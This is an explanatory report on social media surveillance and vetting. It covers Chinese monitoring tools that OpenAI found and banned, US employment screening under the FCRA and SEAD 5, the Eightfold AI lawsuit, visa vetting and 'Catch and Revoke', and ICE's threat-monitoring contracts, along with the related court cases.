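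Posting from abroad offers limited safety. In 2019 a court in Wuhan sentenced Luo Daiqing, a student at the University of Minnesota, to six months in prison for tweets he had posted while in the United States, Axios reported. Twitter was blocked in China, so few people there could have seen them. In 2021 The Washington Post reviewed hundreds of Chinese procurement documents and found that police, military and propaganda bodies were buying systems to collect data from Twitter and Facebook. One state media program was building a database of foreign journalists and academics.

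Language models have begun to take over some of the sorting. In March 2025 TechCrunch described a leaked dataset of 133,000 items, with instructions for a model to flag sensitive content. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty, and the topics to flag included political satire, which keyword filters usually miss. The stated purpose was "public opinion work", but nothing in the files identified who had built the system.

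### What OpenAI found in its own accounts

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China but has found people there using it. In February 2025, the company announced that it had banned a group of accounts whose users wanted help debugging code and writing sales pitches for a monitoring tool they called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". The users said the tool collected posts from platforms including X, Facebook and Telegram, looked for discussion of protests over human rights in China, and sent reports to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents in the United States, Germany and Britain. The tool seemed to run on other companies' models, including a version of Meta's freely available Llama.

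In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning more accounts that appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. One user asked for help planning a "probe" that would search foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content, and said it was for a government client. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn police about travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

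These disclosures are good evidence that some people in China were designing or selling such tools, but weak evidence that the tools worked or even existed. OpenAI saw what users typed, which was largely sales material and proposals, and vendors in any country exaggerate. It could not see whether an embassy ever received a report. It also published summaries rather than full conversations, so outsiders have to trust its judgment about who the users were.

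The evidence is stronger in a case from February 2026. A user with apparent links to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign to silence critics abroad. The reports mentioned a false rumor that one dissident had died, and OpenAI's investigators found matching posts online. The posts support the account of harassment, but they do not show how the campaign found its targets or whether AI monitoring helped.

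OpenAI's reports are also a poor guide to how common such projects are. They include only people who used an American service, attracted attention and lost their accounts. They would omit a Chinese agency running an open model on its own computers, or an agency in another country that monitors social media under a contract with an AI company.

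## How are public posts used to check job applicants and security-clearance holders?

Many employers look applicants up online themselves. Others pay a screening firm to report on an applicant's public posts. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives applicants rights to notice and correction when an employer uses such a firm. Federal agencies that grant security clearances follow a separate rule, Security Executive Agent Directive 5.

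Estimates of how common these checks are depend on the question asked. *What's on Job Seekers' Social Media Sites?* (Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2020) cites surveys in which at least 70% of recruiters and hiring managers searched applicants' accounts. *Social media information in assessment and implications for minoritized social identities* (Dahunsi, Luu and colleagues) cites a 2016 figure of 43% for human resources staff who used social media to judge whether an applicant would fit in.

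### How a screening firm builds a report

The firm usually starts with the applicant's name, email address, phone number and résumé. Software uses these to find accounts that may belong to the applicant, a step called entity resolution. At careful firms, a person then compares photographs, employers and places before accepting a match. A wrong match is the most damaging mistake the firm can make, because the firm will then judge the applicant by a stranger's posts.

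Even a low rate of mistaken matches affects many people. Suppose a firm matches 2% of applicants to a stranger's account, and 5% of accounts contain something an employer would object to. One applicant in 1,000 would then get a bad report because of someone else's posts, or about 1,000 people if the firm screened a million. People with common names would be affected most often.

A similar case has already occurred in credit reporting. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because the credit bureau TransUnion had labeled him a possible match for someone on a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and it had put the same label on the files of 8,184 other people who later joined his lawsuit.

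After matching the accounts, the firm sorts posts into categories such as threats, bigotry, sexual material and illegal drugs. Classifiers misclassify jokes, slang and dialect here, as they do in threat detection. They can also detect a word correctly and still produce a useless report. In January 2020 a worker tweeted pages from their own background report and said it ran to more than 300 pages and listed every tweet they had "liked" that contained a particular swearword.

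The firm then removes protected characteristics, such as race, religion and disability, which American employers generally may not hold against an applicant. This is the best argument for hiring a firm, because a manager who browses a profile can't avoid seeing these characteristics. Zhang and colleagues found that job seekers' Facebook pages often revealed such information. They also compared 140 applicants' pages with recruiters' evaluations and found that recruiters rated single applicants lower than those who were married or in a relationship, according to the University of Iowa (2021).

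Removing every sign of a characteristic from a report is difficult. A firm can black out the word "Muslim" but leave in a complaint about working during Ramadan. Similarly, if a report omits the woman's question about her epilepsy drug but lists her account on the open patients' forum where she asked it, the report still reveals that she is probably ill.

Finally, the firm delivers the report, often with a screenshot, date and category for each post. A screenshot lets the applicant point out that the account isn't theirs or explain that the post was a joke. A bare score or "fail" gives the applicant much less to respond to, and a busy employer may not look any further.

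### Consent, notice and disputes in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers much more than credit. When Senator William Proxmire introduced it, he described a company whose files on 45 million people recorded their drinking, marital quarrels and affairs, based mostly on conversations with neighbors. The complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a 2026 lawsuit, cites this history to argue that Congress was worried about secret files of every kind.

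A firm becomes a "consumer reporting agency" if it regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, in order to supply consumer reports to others. A "consumer report" is any communication from such an agency that bears on someone's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life, and that the recipient is expected to use in deciding on a job, credit or insurance. A firm that sells employers reports on applicants' posts fits this description easily. The process should then go as follows:

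1. **Consent.** The employer tells the applicant, in a separate document, that it may obtain a report. The applicant agrees in writing.
2. **Certification.** The employer promises the firm that it will follow the Act and will not use the report to discriminate illegally.
3. **Accuracy.** The firm follows reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible. It generally leaves out unfavorable information more than seven years old, unless the job pays $75,000 or more.
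4. **Warning.** Before rejecting someone even partly because of the report, the employer sends the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights.
5. **Final notice.** After the rejection, the employer names the firm and explains how to dispute the report.
6. **Dispute.** The applicant tells the firm what is wrong. The firm investigates for free, normally within 30 days, and corrects or deletes whatever is wrong or impossible to verify.

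These steps work best against mistaken identity, because the applicant can show that the account belongs to someone else. They help less if the post is genuine and the employer dislikes it. The employer doesn't have to keep the job open during the 30 days, so an applicant can lose the job even if the dispute succeeds.

The Act's largest gap is that it does not apply when a manager does the searching. An applicant rejected after a manager looks through Instagram gets no notice, no copy of the findings and no way to discover that the manager read the wrong person's page.

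Applicants can sue over violations, but where they sue matters. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people could seek damages in federal court over the false label. TransUnion had sent only their reports to businesses, so only they had suffered a concrete enough injury. State courts may be more open to such suits. *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement* (Fliegel and Simons, 2026) reports that a California court ruled that people suing under the Act there need no concrete injury, though the state's appeals courts are split on the question.

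### From Social Intelligence to Eightfold

In 2011, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce the Act, investigated Social Intelligence, a start-up that searched applicants' public posts for employers. In a letter that May, they treated the company as a consumer reporting agency and closed the inquiry without taking action. They wrote that closing the inquiry did not mean the company had complied with the law, though some people took the decision as official approval.

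The next year, the FTC charged Spokeo, which sold profiles that included social network data, with marketing them to recruiters without following the Act. Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle. The company had said on its website that it was not a consumer reporting agency, but the FTC gave more weight to how it sold its profiles.

Newer hiring software often ranks applicants instead of listing their posts, which makes it harder to tell whether the Act applies. On January 20, 2026, two California job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. They allege that Eightfold gathers applicants' social media profiles, location data and device activity without their knowledge, then scores their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. According to the complaint, employers often discard low-scoring applications unread, and applicants can't see or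 correct the data. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert".

Eightfold disputes the claims (Kulp, 2026, *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft*). In a July brief, it described itself as a software company that neither compiles dossiers from outside sources nor sells reports (summarized in MLex, 2026, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*). In TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, trial lawyer Jon Polenberg defends that position, arguing that a company selling database software does not become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it, and that responsibility should fall on whoever controls the system.

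Polenberg's argument is convincing if the software only compares a résumé with a job description, but much weaker if Eightfold adds information that neither the applicant nor the employer supplied. The complaint quotes Eightfold sales material advertising profiles of more than a billion people and data from sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub. Eightfold says it uses data that candidates intentionally shared or customers provided.

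In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which also enforces the Act, issued guidance that supported the plaintiffs on this point. Under the guidance, a company selling hiring scores could be a reporting agency if it drew on data from public sources or other employers. The Trump administration withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the withdrawal did not change the statute (Epstein Becker Green, *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, 2026).

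A 2015 ruling by a federal judge in the same district may help Eightfold. Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn’s “Reference Searches” Function Is Not a* (2015) describes how the judge dismissed a suit over a LinkedIn feature that showed employers people who had worked at the same places as an applicant. LinkedIn's users had supplied their work histories because they wanted others to see them, and Eightfold could argue the same about its candidates. But Eightfold gives employers a prediction about the applicant, whereas LinkedIn gave them a list of possible references.

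Eightfold moved the case to federal court and asked the court to dismiss it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled by the start of September. At this stage the judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so her decision will not settle what Eightfold collected. A victory for Eightfold would do little to help firms that sell reports on individual applicants' posts, since they are much more like Social Intelligence.

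Some states have begun to require employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring, whether or not the software counts as a reporting agency. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. From October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to name the tool and describe what personal data it analyzes, according to Epstein Becker Green.

### Security clearances and the ban on demanding passwords

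People who apply for a US security clearance agree to a far more intrusive investigation than most job applicants, but the rules on checking their social media are fairly protective. Those rules, set out in Security Executive Agent Directive 5 (SEAD 5), took effect in May 2016 and also cover sensitive government jobs that do not involve classified information. Agencies may check public posts but don't have to, according to ODNI's *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016).

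The directive, Security Executive Agent's *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), sets these limits:

- Investigators may start only after the person has signed a release that mentions social media.
- They may collect only public information that bears on the official criteria for a clearance.
- They may not ask for passwords, make the person log in to a private account, or send a friend request to get past privacy settings. They also may not get someone else to do this for them.
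- They generally may not investigate other people who appear in the posts, or keep information about them that is irrelevant to the case.

SEAD 5 also requires investigators to make "reasonably exhaustive efforts" to verify that a damaging post concerns the right person, and it bars agencies from denying or revoking a clearance solely because of unverified information. Someone who loses a clearance can ask for a review. A private employer that reads an applicant's page itself has no such duty under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. However, more than two dozen states bar private employers from demanding passwords.

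The ban on looking behind privacy settings means that checks can miss leaks in private groups. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guard member with a top secret clearance, shared classified documents with an invitation-only group on the chat service Discord before his arrest in 2023. A check of public posts under SEAD 5 could not have reached that group. Checking private groups, however, would mean reading the private conversations of millions of employees and their friends.

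Since 2016 the government has been replacing reinvestigations, done every five or ten years, with "continuous vetting", in which software regularly checks criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records. By October 2021 the Defense Department had enrolled its entire cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people. SEAD 5 would allow agencies to add public posts to these checks, because it covers people who already hold clearances and directs agencies to automate collection as far as practicable. Security Informed reported that the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a trade association, has urged officials to decide which public sources to use to watch for insider threats.

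Frequent checks on so many people would create a lot of work. If a monthly scan of posts wrongly raised a concern about one person in 1,000, investigators would have 3,600 false concerns to resolve every month. To comply with SEAD 5, they would have to verify each one thoroughly. Otherwise, the protection against mistaken identity would not work in practice.

### Relevance, notice and automated decisions in Europe

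European law also covers employers who search applicants' posts themselves. In a 2017 opinion, the EU's data protection regulators said that an employer should consider whether the applicant uses the account for work or privately. The employer may collect only what is necessary and relevant to the job, must tell applicants about the search (in the job advertisement, for example), and should delete the results once it's clear that the person won't be hired. Employers can rarely rely on consent as their legal basis under the GDPR, because few applicants feel free to refuse.

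Finland is stricter. Employers there may handle only information directly necessary for the employment relationship, even if the applicant agrees to more. They must get it mainly from the applicant, and usually need the applicant's consent to collect it from other sources.

Under government guidance since 2022, schools in England should consider searching online for shortlisted candidates, to find anything relevant to children's safety that they might want to discuss at interview. Schools should also tell candidates that they may search. A candidate can then explain a misleading result in person before the school decides.

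Companies do not always follow these rules. In 2024 Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names. Others collected far more information than they needed and kept it indefinitely, building large databases of potential candidates without the candidates' knowledge.

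The GDPR also generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies on it heavily. A vendor like Eightfold would therefore find it harder in Europe to argue that only the employer decides. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the general restriction on automated decisions, but employers must still tell people about such decisions and let them object and get a human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or religion.

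### Do the checks predict anything?

In the best-known test, recruiters could not predict applicants' job performance from their Facebook profiles. For *Social Media for Selection?*, Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016) saved the profiles of 416 students who were applying for full-time jobs and asked 86 recruiters to rate them. They later obtained performance ratings from the supervisors of 142 of the students.

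Students whose Facebook profiles recruiters rated highly did no better at work, and perhaps slightly worse. The correlations between recruiters' and supervisors' ratings ranged from −0.13 to −0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Recruiters' ratings were also almost unrelated to whether students left their jobs, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.01. The ratings added nothing to what employers could learn from tests of cognitive ability and personality, and they tended to favor women and White applicants.

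With only 142 supervisor ratings, the study could have missed a weak relationship. The plausible range for the correlation of −0.04 is about −0.20 to 0.13. Even 0.13 would be poor compared with the correlation of about 0.42 that a 2022 review by Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions.

Giving recruiters training and a fixed set of things to look for did not seem to improve predictions of performance or intention to quit when Zhang and colleagues tested it with 81 job seekers. This is weaker evidence because a correlation below about 0.22 would be hard to distinguish from chance in a sample this small.

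AI might find patterns that recruiters miss, but its guesses about applicants' personalities won't tell an employer much about how they would perform. A 2018 review by Danny Azucar and colleagues found that software could predict personality traits from people's online activity with only moderate accuracy (correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4). Some of these traits are related to job performance, but only modestly, and a personality questionnaire measures them more directly.

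None of these studies tested screening firms' usual, more limited claim that they can find applicants who have posted threats or bigotry. An employer may reasonably refuse to hire someone who threatens colleagues online, whether or not the threat predicts violence. Researchers would have to follow many thousands of new employees to learn whether such posts predict violence at work, because so few employees ever attack anyone.

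## How are social media posts used to vet visa applicants and immigrants?

The US government checks the social media accounts of far more visa applicants than security clearance applicants, and visa applicants have much less protection. Clearance investigators have to respect privacy settings, but the State Department tells foreign students to set their profiles to public.

Until 2025 the government mostly expanded the collection of account names. Since then it has also refused and revoked visas over opinions that it could not punish a citizen for expressing.

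### From an optional question to a compulsory one

Citizens of about 40 countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan, can visit the United States for up to 90 days without a visa if they fill in an online form. In December 2016 Customs and Border Protection (CBP) added an optional question about social media accounts to the form. Pressure for such checks had grown since the San Bernardino attack, because one of the attackers had entered on a fiancé visa. The FBI's director said that the attackers had discussed jihad in private messages, which a check of public posts would have missed.

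Since May 2019, the State Department has required applicants to list on their visa forms every account name, including pseudonyms, that they have used on any of twenty social media platforms in the past five years. The government keeps the names and sometimes shares them with other governments, according to *Doc Society Int. Documentary Assn v. Pompeo and Wolf* (2019), the complaint in a lawsuit by two organizations that promote documentary films. Sharing the names could endanger a filmmaker who criticizes their own government under a pseudonym.

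A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in 2023, reasoning in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Doc Society v. Pompeo* that the Constitution and Congress give the government wide discretion over whom to admit. The case has since ended, according to the Knight Institute's *Doc Society v. Rubio*, and the rule is still in force.

In September 2019 DHS also proposed requiring social media account names from visa-waiver travelers and from people applying for green cards, citizenship and other benefits, about 33 million people a year. Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information like this, and must show that it has "practical utility". In April 2021 the budget office refused because DHS had not adequately shown that account names were useful. To ask again, DHS would have to show that the benefits outweighed the financial cost and social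 harm.

The refusal was partly political, since President Biden had by then revoked the order behind the proposal. But there was also little evidence that the checks worked. The 2017 review had found that DHS was piloting tools without defining success. In 2023 The New York Times reported on documents in which intelligence officials concluded that the social media names collected on visa forms had added no value to screening. The State Department kept collecting them because the budget office had approved its forms in 2019.

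On his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to screen foreigners "to the maximum degree possible". In March, USCIS, the DHS agency that decides immigration applications, revived the plan to collect account names. The *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes how the State Department then began reviewing more applicants' posts in stages. On March 25, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio ordered a mandatory social media check for certain student and exchange applicants. A trial in May covered anyone applying for a visa to go to Harvard. Consular officers asked these applicants to make their posts public, and considered whether a private account, or no account at all, made an applicant less credible. In June, the department extended the review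 to all student and exchange applicants.

Treating a lack of public posts as a warning sign creates a new kind of false alarm. An applicant may keep an account private because of a violent former partner or a repressive government at home, and some people don't use social media.

### Who faces checks now

The rules depend on what a person is applying for:

| Group | What the government asks or checks |
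|---|---|
| Visa-waiver travelers | Optional question since 2016. In December 2025 CBP proposed making it compulsory, covering the past five years |
| Nearly all visa applicants | Must list accounts from the past five years |
| Student and exchange applicants | Since June 2025, must also set profiles to public for review |
| Applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas, and their dependents | The same, since December 2025 |
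| Applicants in some other visa categories | Reviewed since March 30, 2026 |
| People in the country applying for green cards, work permits or other benefits | USCIS may count antisemitic activity online against them (since April 2025) and also looks for "anti-American" views (since August 2025) |
| Visa holders who are not applying for anything | "Continuous vetting", though the government disputes that this includes everyone's social media |

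CBP's proposal for visa-waiver travelers needs approval from the same budget office that turned down the similar request in 2021.

USCIS reported completing only 12,502 individual social media checks in fiscal year 2025, though it calls its vetting program "robust". It receives roughly ten million applications and petitions a year, so the checks can have covered only a tiny fraction of them. The figure also doesn't show how many checks found a threat.

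The last row of the table matters most to people already living in the country. In August 2025 the Associated Press reported that the government was reviewing all 55 million foreigners who held US visas, including their social media accounts. Government lawyers now say the part about social media was wrong. They argue that the State Department would have had no reason to announce a review of H-1B applicants in December if it had been checking every visa holder since August. That inference is reasonable, but officials have also said publicly that "EVERYONE" is subject to monitoring, so visa holders can't easily tell whether anyone is reading their posts.

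Germany has used online data to vet asylum seekers for a narrower purpose. Since 2017 its migration office has been allowed to search for clues to identity and nationality on the phones of applicants who have no valid passport. Software summarizes details such as the languages of their messages, the countries they call and the names they use in apps. In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for an Afghan woman whose phone the office had searched at the start of her case. It held that the office should first have tried less intrusive methods, such as examining her other documents. A phone contains far more private material than a public profile, but German officials were checking where applicants came from, while USCIS also considers applicants' opinions.

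### "Catch and Revoke"

The State Department launched "Catch and Revoke" on March 6, 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes it as an initiative to revoke the visas of students who engaged in "pro-Hamas" activity. It began with foreign students already in the United States, many of whom had joined the campus protests over the war in Gaza. Axios, which first reported on it, cited officials who said AI would help review tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts.

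The government has published very little about that AI and has not disclosed the model, what counts as support for Hamas, or the error rate. The best evidence about how officials chose their targets comes from testimony in *AAUP v. Rubio*, which mostly describes people reading files. Homeland Security formed a "Tiger Team" of analysts to research protesters. A senior official testified that the team received a list of more than 5,000 names, most from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles people it accuses of hating Israel or Jews. The analysts wrote reports on 100 to 200 people.

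Government lawyers also say that officials did not use surveillance technology or a screening program to identify the three green card holders in the best-known cases. If that is true, the arrests that frightened students most provide little evidence about automated monitoring. They show that an agency can get its leads from a private group's open-source research, which may be selective or wrong. AI may still have been involved in less prominent cases.

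Officials can remove someone over their posts on several legal grounds. In a March 2025 cable to consular officers, Rubio cited the laws that exclude people who have certain links to terrorism, including endorsing terrorist activity, or who come to the country to break the law. He reminded the officers that they may not revoke a visa on suspicion alone. But the State Department in Washington has broader discretion to revoke visas, and courts can generally review its decision only if the government then tries to deport the person because the visa was revoked. Officials used another law against green card holders such as Mahmoud Khalil, a protest leader at Columbia University. It lets the secretary of state declare that someone's presence would harm foreign policy.

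The case of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, shows how little the government needs to use this discretionary power. She had co-written an article in the student newspaper criticizing the university's response to the war in Gaza. The State Department revoked her visa without telling her, and masked agents arrested her on the street in March 2025. The Washington Post later reported that a State Department memo written before the arrest had found no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or supported a terrorist organization.

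The grounds have since expanded beyond the war in Gaza. In September 2025, after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, the State Department told consular officers to take "appropriate action" over foreigners' comments about it. In October the department said it had revoked six people's visas over such comments.

Nobody outside the government knows how many visas Catch and Revoke has ended. In late March 2025 Rubio said the number might be more than 300. In August the State Department said it had revoked more than 6,000 student visas that year, about 4,000 of them because the holders had broken the law and 200 to 300 for supporting terrorism. By January 2026 it reported more than 100,000 revocations of all kinds, including about 8,000 student visas. These totals consist largely of cases such as drunk driving, assault and theft, so they greatly overstate the role of social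 media. The 200 to 300 terrorism cases are more relevant, but the department did not say how many of them began with a post, or what the people had written.

The government argues that a visa is a privilege, not a right, and that a country may refuse guests who support its enemies. Rubio has said that the State Department would not have given a visa to a student who admitted planning to join disruptive protests, so it may revoke the visa if it learns of such plans later. An officer can refuse a visa without proof of a crime, and can act before anyone is hurt. This argument is persuasive for an applicant abroad who praises a massacre, but weaker for a student who has lived in the country lawfully for years and criticizes a government, because the First Amendment also protects foreigners in the United States. Courts disagree about how far it limits deportation.

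### AAUP v. Rubio

In March 2025, the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), three of its chapters and the Middle East Studies Association sued to challenge what they called an "ideological-deportation policy" of arresting and deporting noncitizens over pro-Palestinian speech.

The government asked Judge William Young in Boston to dismiss the case, arguing that immigration law barred him from hearing it. He refused in April. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025), he held that the groups were challenging a broad policy rather than anyone's deportation order, and that their noncitizen members' fear was reasonable. However, he dismissed a claim that the policy was unconstitutionally vague, because the Constitution's clarity requirement does not apply to an unwritten policy.

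The case went to trial in July. Noncitizen professors testified that they had given up articles, protests and foreign travel. On September 30, 2025, Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment. He found that Rubio and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had deliberately used their powers to silence pro-Palestinian noncitizens. *Federal Judge Rules That Trump Administration Violated First Amendment*, published by the plaintiff union Rutgers AAUP-AFT, quotes the union's president as saying that the ruling "merely affirms all of our First Amendment rights".

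The remedy was much narrower than the finding. In January 2026 Young ordered that if the government changed the immigration status of a noncitizen who belonged to one of the groups, courts should presume retaliation unless the government showed a proper reason. Other foreign students and professors did not get this protection. The government appealed.

The State Department lost another case over visas and opinions in July 2026. It had announced the previous year that it would deny visas to people who worked in content moderation or disinformation research, according to Techdirt. A federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the policy because it probably targeted people for protected viewpoints, Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports. A rule aimed at particular opinions is much harder to defend than one that requires account names from nearly every applicant,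 whatever their views. A judge in the same court had deferred to the government on that broader rule in the documentary makers' case.

### UAW v. State Department

*UAW v. State Department* directly challenges the monitoring of posts, whereas *AAUP v. Rubio* was mainly about arrests and deportations. The United Auto Workers (UAW), the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers filed the suit in Manhattan on October 16, 2025. The UAW represents many graduate students as well as autoworkers. The unions claimed that the monitoring had chilled the speech of thousands of members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders' Online Speech* (2025).

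In their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), the unions allege that several agencies run a joint, partly AI-based program to "surveil, intimidate, and silence" noncitizens with disfavored views. They object to the targeting of particular viewpoints, to officials' threats, and to requiring people to disclose their social media accounts and make them public. They also say that their members can no longer hear from colleagues who now keep quiet.

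The unions surveyed their members. The table includes only people who already knew about the monitoring:

| Union | Answered | Changed their social media use | Noncitizens who answered | Noncitizens who changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | 770 | 471 (61%) | 257 | 217 (84%) |
| CWA | 126 | 41 (33%) | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| AFT | 1,008 | 332 (33%) | 54 | 43 (80%) |

Members most often changed what they posted about the Trump administration or about Israel and the Palestinians. They deleted posts, locked accounts or stopped posting. Some also stayed away from protests and union meetings, although others became more involved in their union.

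The complaint also describes 23 anonymous members, all visa or green card holders. One told the union that "even something small could get you in trouble". Another skipped Labor Day activities while waiting for a decision from USCIS.

These figures can't show how common self-censorship is among foreign students and workers. The UAW alone has about 120,000 members in higher education, and most of them did not answer the survey. The survey also described the program as "viewpoint-driven monitoring", which is what the unions have to prove. Still, the responses are strong evidence that some people changed their behavior, and in most cases an organization needs only one injured member to have standing to sue.

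Of the 844 union members who changed their social media use, 580 were citizens, who have no visa to revoke. Government lawyers argue that these members misunderstood the program. The unions reply that citizens were protecting noncitizen friends, students and relatives. Of the 332 AFT members who changed their behavior, 270 mentioned fear of scrutiny of themselves or people close to them. Both explanations could be true, and either way the fear has spread well beyond the people the government says it checks.

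### The arguments on standing

The government asked Judge Alvin Hellerstein to dismiss the case without considering whether the monitoring was legal. It argued that the unions had combined unrelated actions by different agencies into a single imaginary program. It also said that *Laird v. Tatum* required the unions to show a real and imminent threat to a particular member. But 21 of the 23 anonymous members had no application pending, and the unions did not identify anyone whom USCIS had refused a benefit because of its social media checks.

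The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also argued that free speech for immigrants was outside a labor union's expertise. The unions had hired an immigration lawyer and run training on online privacy, but the government argued that they had chosen to spend that money and could not count it as an injury.

The unions, whose lawyers included the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, replied in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). They argued that their members did not have to wait for a refusal, because the government was already watching and threatening them. The activists in *Laird*, they said, could point only to possible future misuse of the Army's files, whereas here officials had announced that they would punish disfavored views and had then publicly arrested people. The unions added that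 members can't organize or bargain together if they are afraid to speak.

The two sides also disagreed about whether a district court could hear the case. Congress requires most challenges to deportation to go through immigration courts and then a federal appeals court. In January 2026 the appeals court in Philadelphia applied that rule to Khalil's First Amendment claims. The appeals court for New York, whose rulings Hellerstein must follow, had interpreted the rule more narrowly in Öztürk's case. The unions also cited a 1999 decision in which the Supreme Court said that one of the limits on district courts does not cover surveillance of a suspected violator.

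The government had the better argument about actual refusals, because the unions had no evidence of any. Its claim that members had little reason to worry is harder to accept, because officials had publicized the arrests as a warning to others. Anyone who wants to stay in the country will also eventually have to renew a visa or file another immigration application, and a sensible student would think about that before posting.

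### What the October 2026 ruling decided

On October 1, 2026, Hellerstein refused to dismiss the case. According to EFF's *A Victory for Freedom of Speech Online* (2026), he found it "objectively reasonable that noncitizens would limit their expression of disfavored viewpoints" because the threat of immigration consequences was credible and the government's crackdown had been heavily publicized. He allowed the unions to pursue claims for harm to their members and to their own ability to associate with those members.

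Femia (2026), in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, calls this the unions' first major ruling. The ruling makes *Laird* less of an obstacle for people who can connect monitoring to a specific, public threat of punishment. But at this stage Hellerstein had to assume that the unions' factual claims were true. He did not find that a single coordinated program exists, that AI selects people for their opinions, or that the monitoring is unconstitutional. He also did not order any agency to stop, so the rules in the earlier table still apply.

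The unions can now seek internal documents and testimony about what software the agencies use, what it searches for and who has lost a visa because of it. Even if they win, another part of immigration law may prevent Hellerstein from ordering officials to stop. The unions say that provision does not cover surveillance, and that even if it did, he could still declare the program unlawful or cancel the policies behind it.

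## When has monitoring gone beyond its stated purpose?

The US government said openly when it launched "Catch and Revoke" that it was looking at students' political activity. Scope creep is harder to prove because the agency usually holds the records of what it promised and what it did.

The best-documented current case is ICE, which pays contractors to look online for threats to its own staff. Some of ICE's planning documents are public, reporters have identified people whom agents confronted over criticism, and a federal judge has ruled in favor of one of those people. No court or inspector has yet ruled on the monitoring itself.

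### ICE's program to protect its staff

The Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which runs the program, is mainly ICE's internal affairs office. ICE describes the office's work as managing security programs, reviewing ICE's operations and investigating alleged misconduct by employees and contractors. Protecting staff from attack fits under "security programs".

In an undated statement of objectives for bidders, ICE said it wanted the monitoring because threats against its leaders, staff and buildings had increased over two years. It said many of the threats began on social media, and some people had gone on to attack ICE facilities and employees' homes. In one purely defensive part of the work, the contractor checks every month what a stranger could find online about senior officials and their families, so that ICE can get the information removed.

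The program also predates the current immigration crackdown. HigherGov lists an earlier threat-monitoring contract whose number suggests it dates from fiscal year 2020. According to HigherGov's *Internet Based Threat Risk Mitigation and Monitoring Services*, ICE extended that contract to September 2025 and planned the new one as a follow-on worth $5 million to $10 million. OPR had also used GOST for the same purpose.

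The statement of objectives has three tiers:

| Tier | Whom or what the contractor protects | Minimum number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Senior leaders and, on request, their immediate families | 12 |
| 2 | ICE employees, facilities and operations in general | 100 |
| 3 | Particular employees, facilities and operations that OPR names | 15 |

In tiers 2 and 3, ICE asked for monitoring of "threats and/or disruptions" to its operations. Disruptions include much more than threats. Someone who posts that ICE vans are parked outside a supermarket, or calls for a protest at a detention center, threatens nobody but may well disrupt an operation.

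The contractor also has to classify social media sentiment as positive, neutral or negative. Its reports should include the "total number of negative references to ICE" next to totals for threats. This figure could help an analyst see whether a rise in threats is part of a rise in all hostile talk, and the total alone identifies no one. But to count lawful criticism, the contractor has to collect and classify it, and ICE could then use those posts for other purposes.

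ICE asked for a report within 24 hours of the contractor identifying a threat. The report should give the person's full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, phone numbers, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history, where the contractor can find them. If the identification is incomplete, the contractor should list possible schools, workplaces, relatives and associates. ICE also asked for psychological profiles, face recognition and the content of deleted messages. One sign that someone might carry out a threat was "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies", which could describe many people who would never hurt anyone.

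ICE prohibits the contractor from entering restricted sources, using software to get around restrictions, interacting with the people it watches, or posing as a real person online. These rules would have barred the fake profile that Memphis police used to befriend activists on Facebook.

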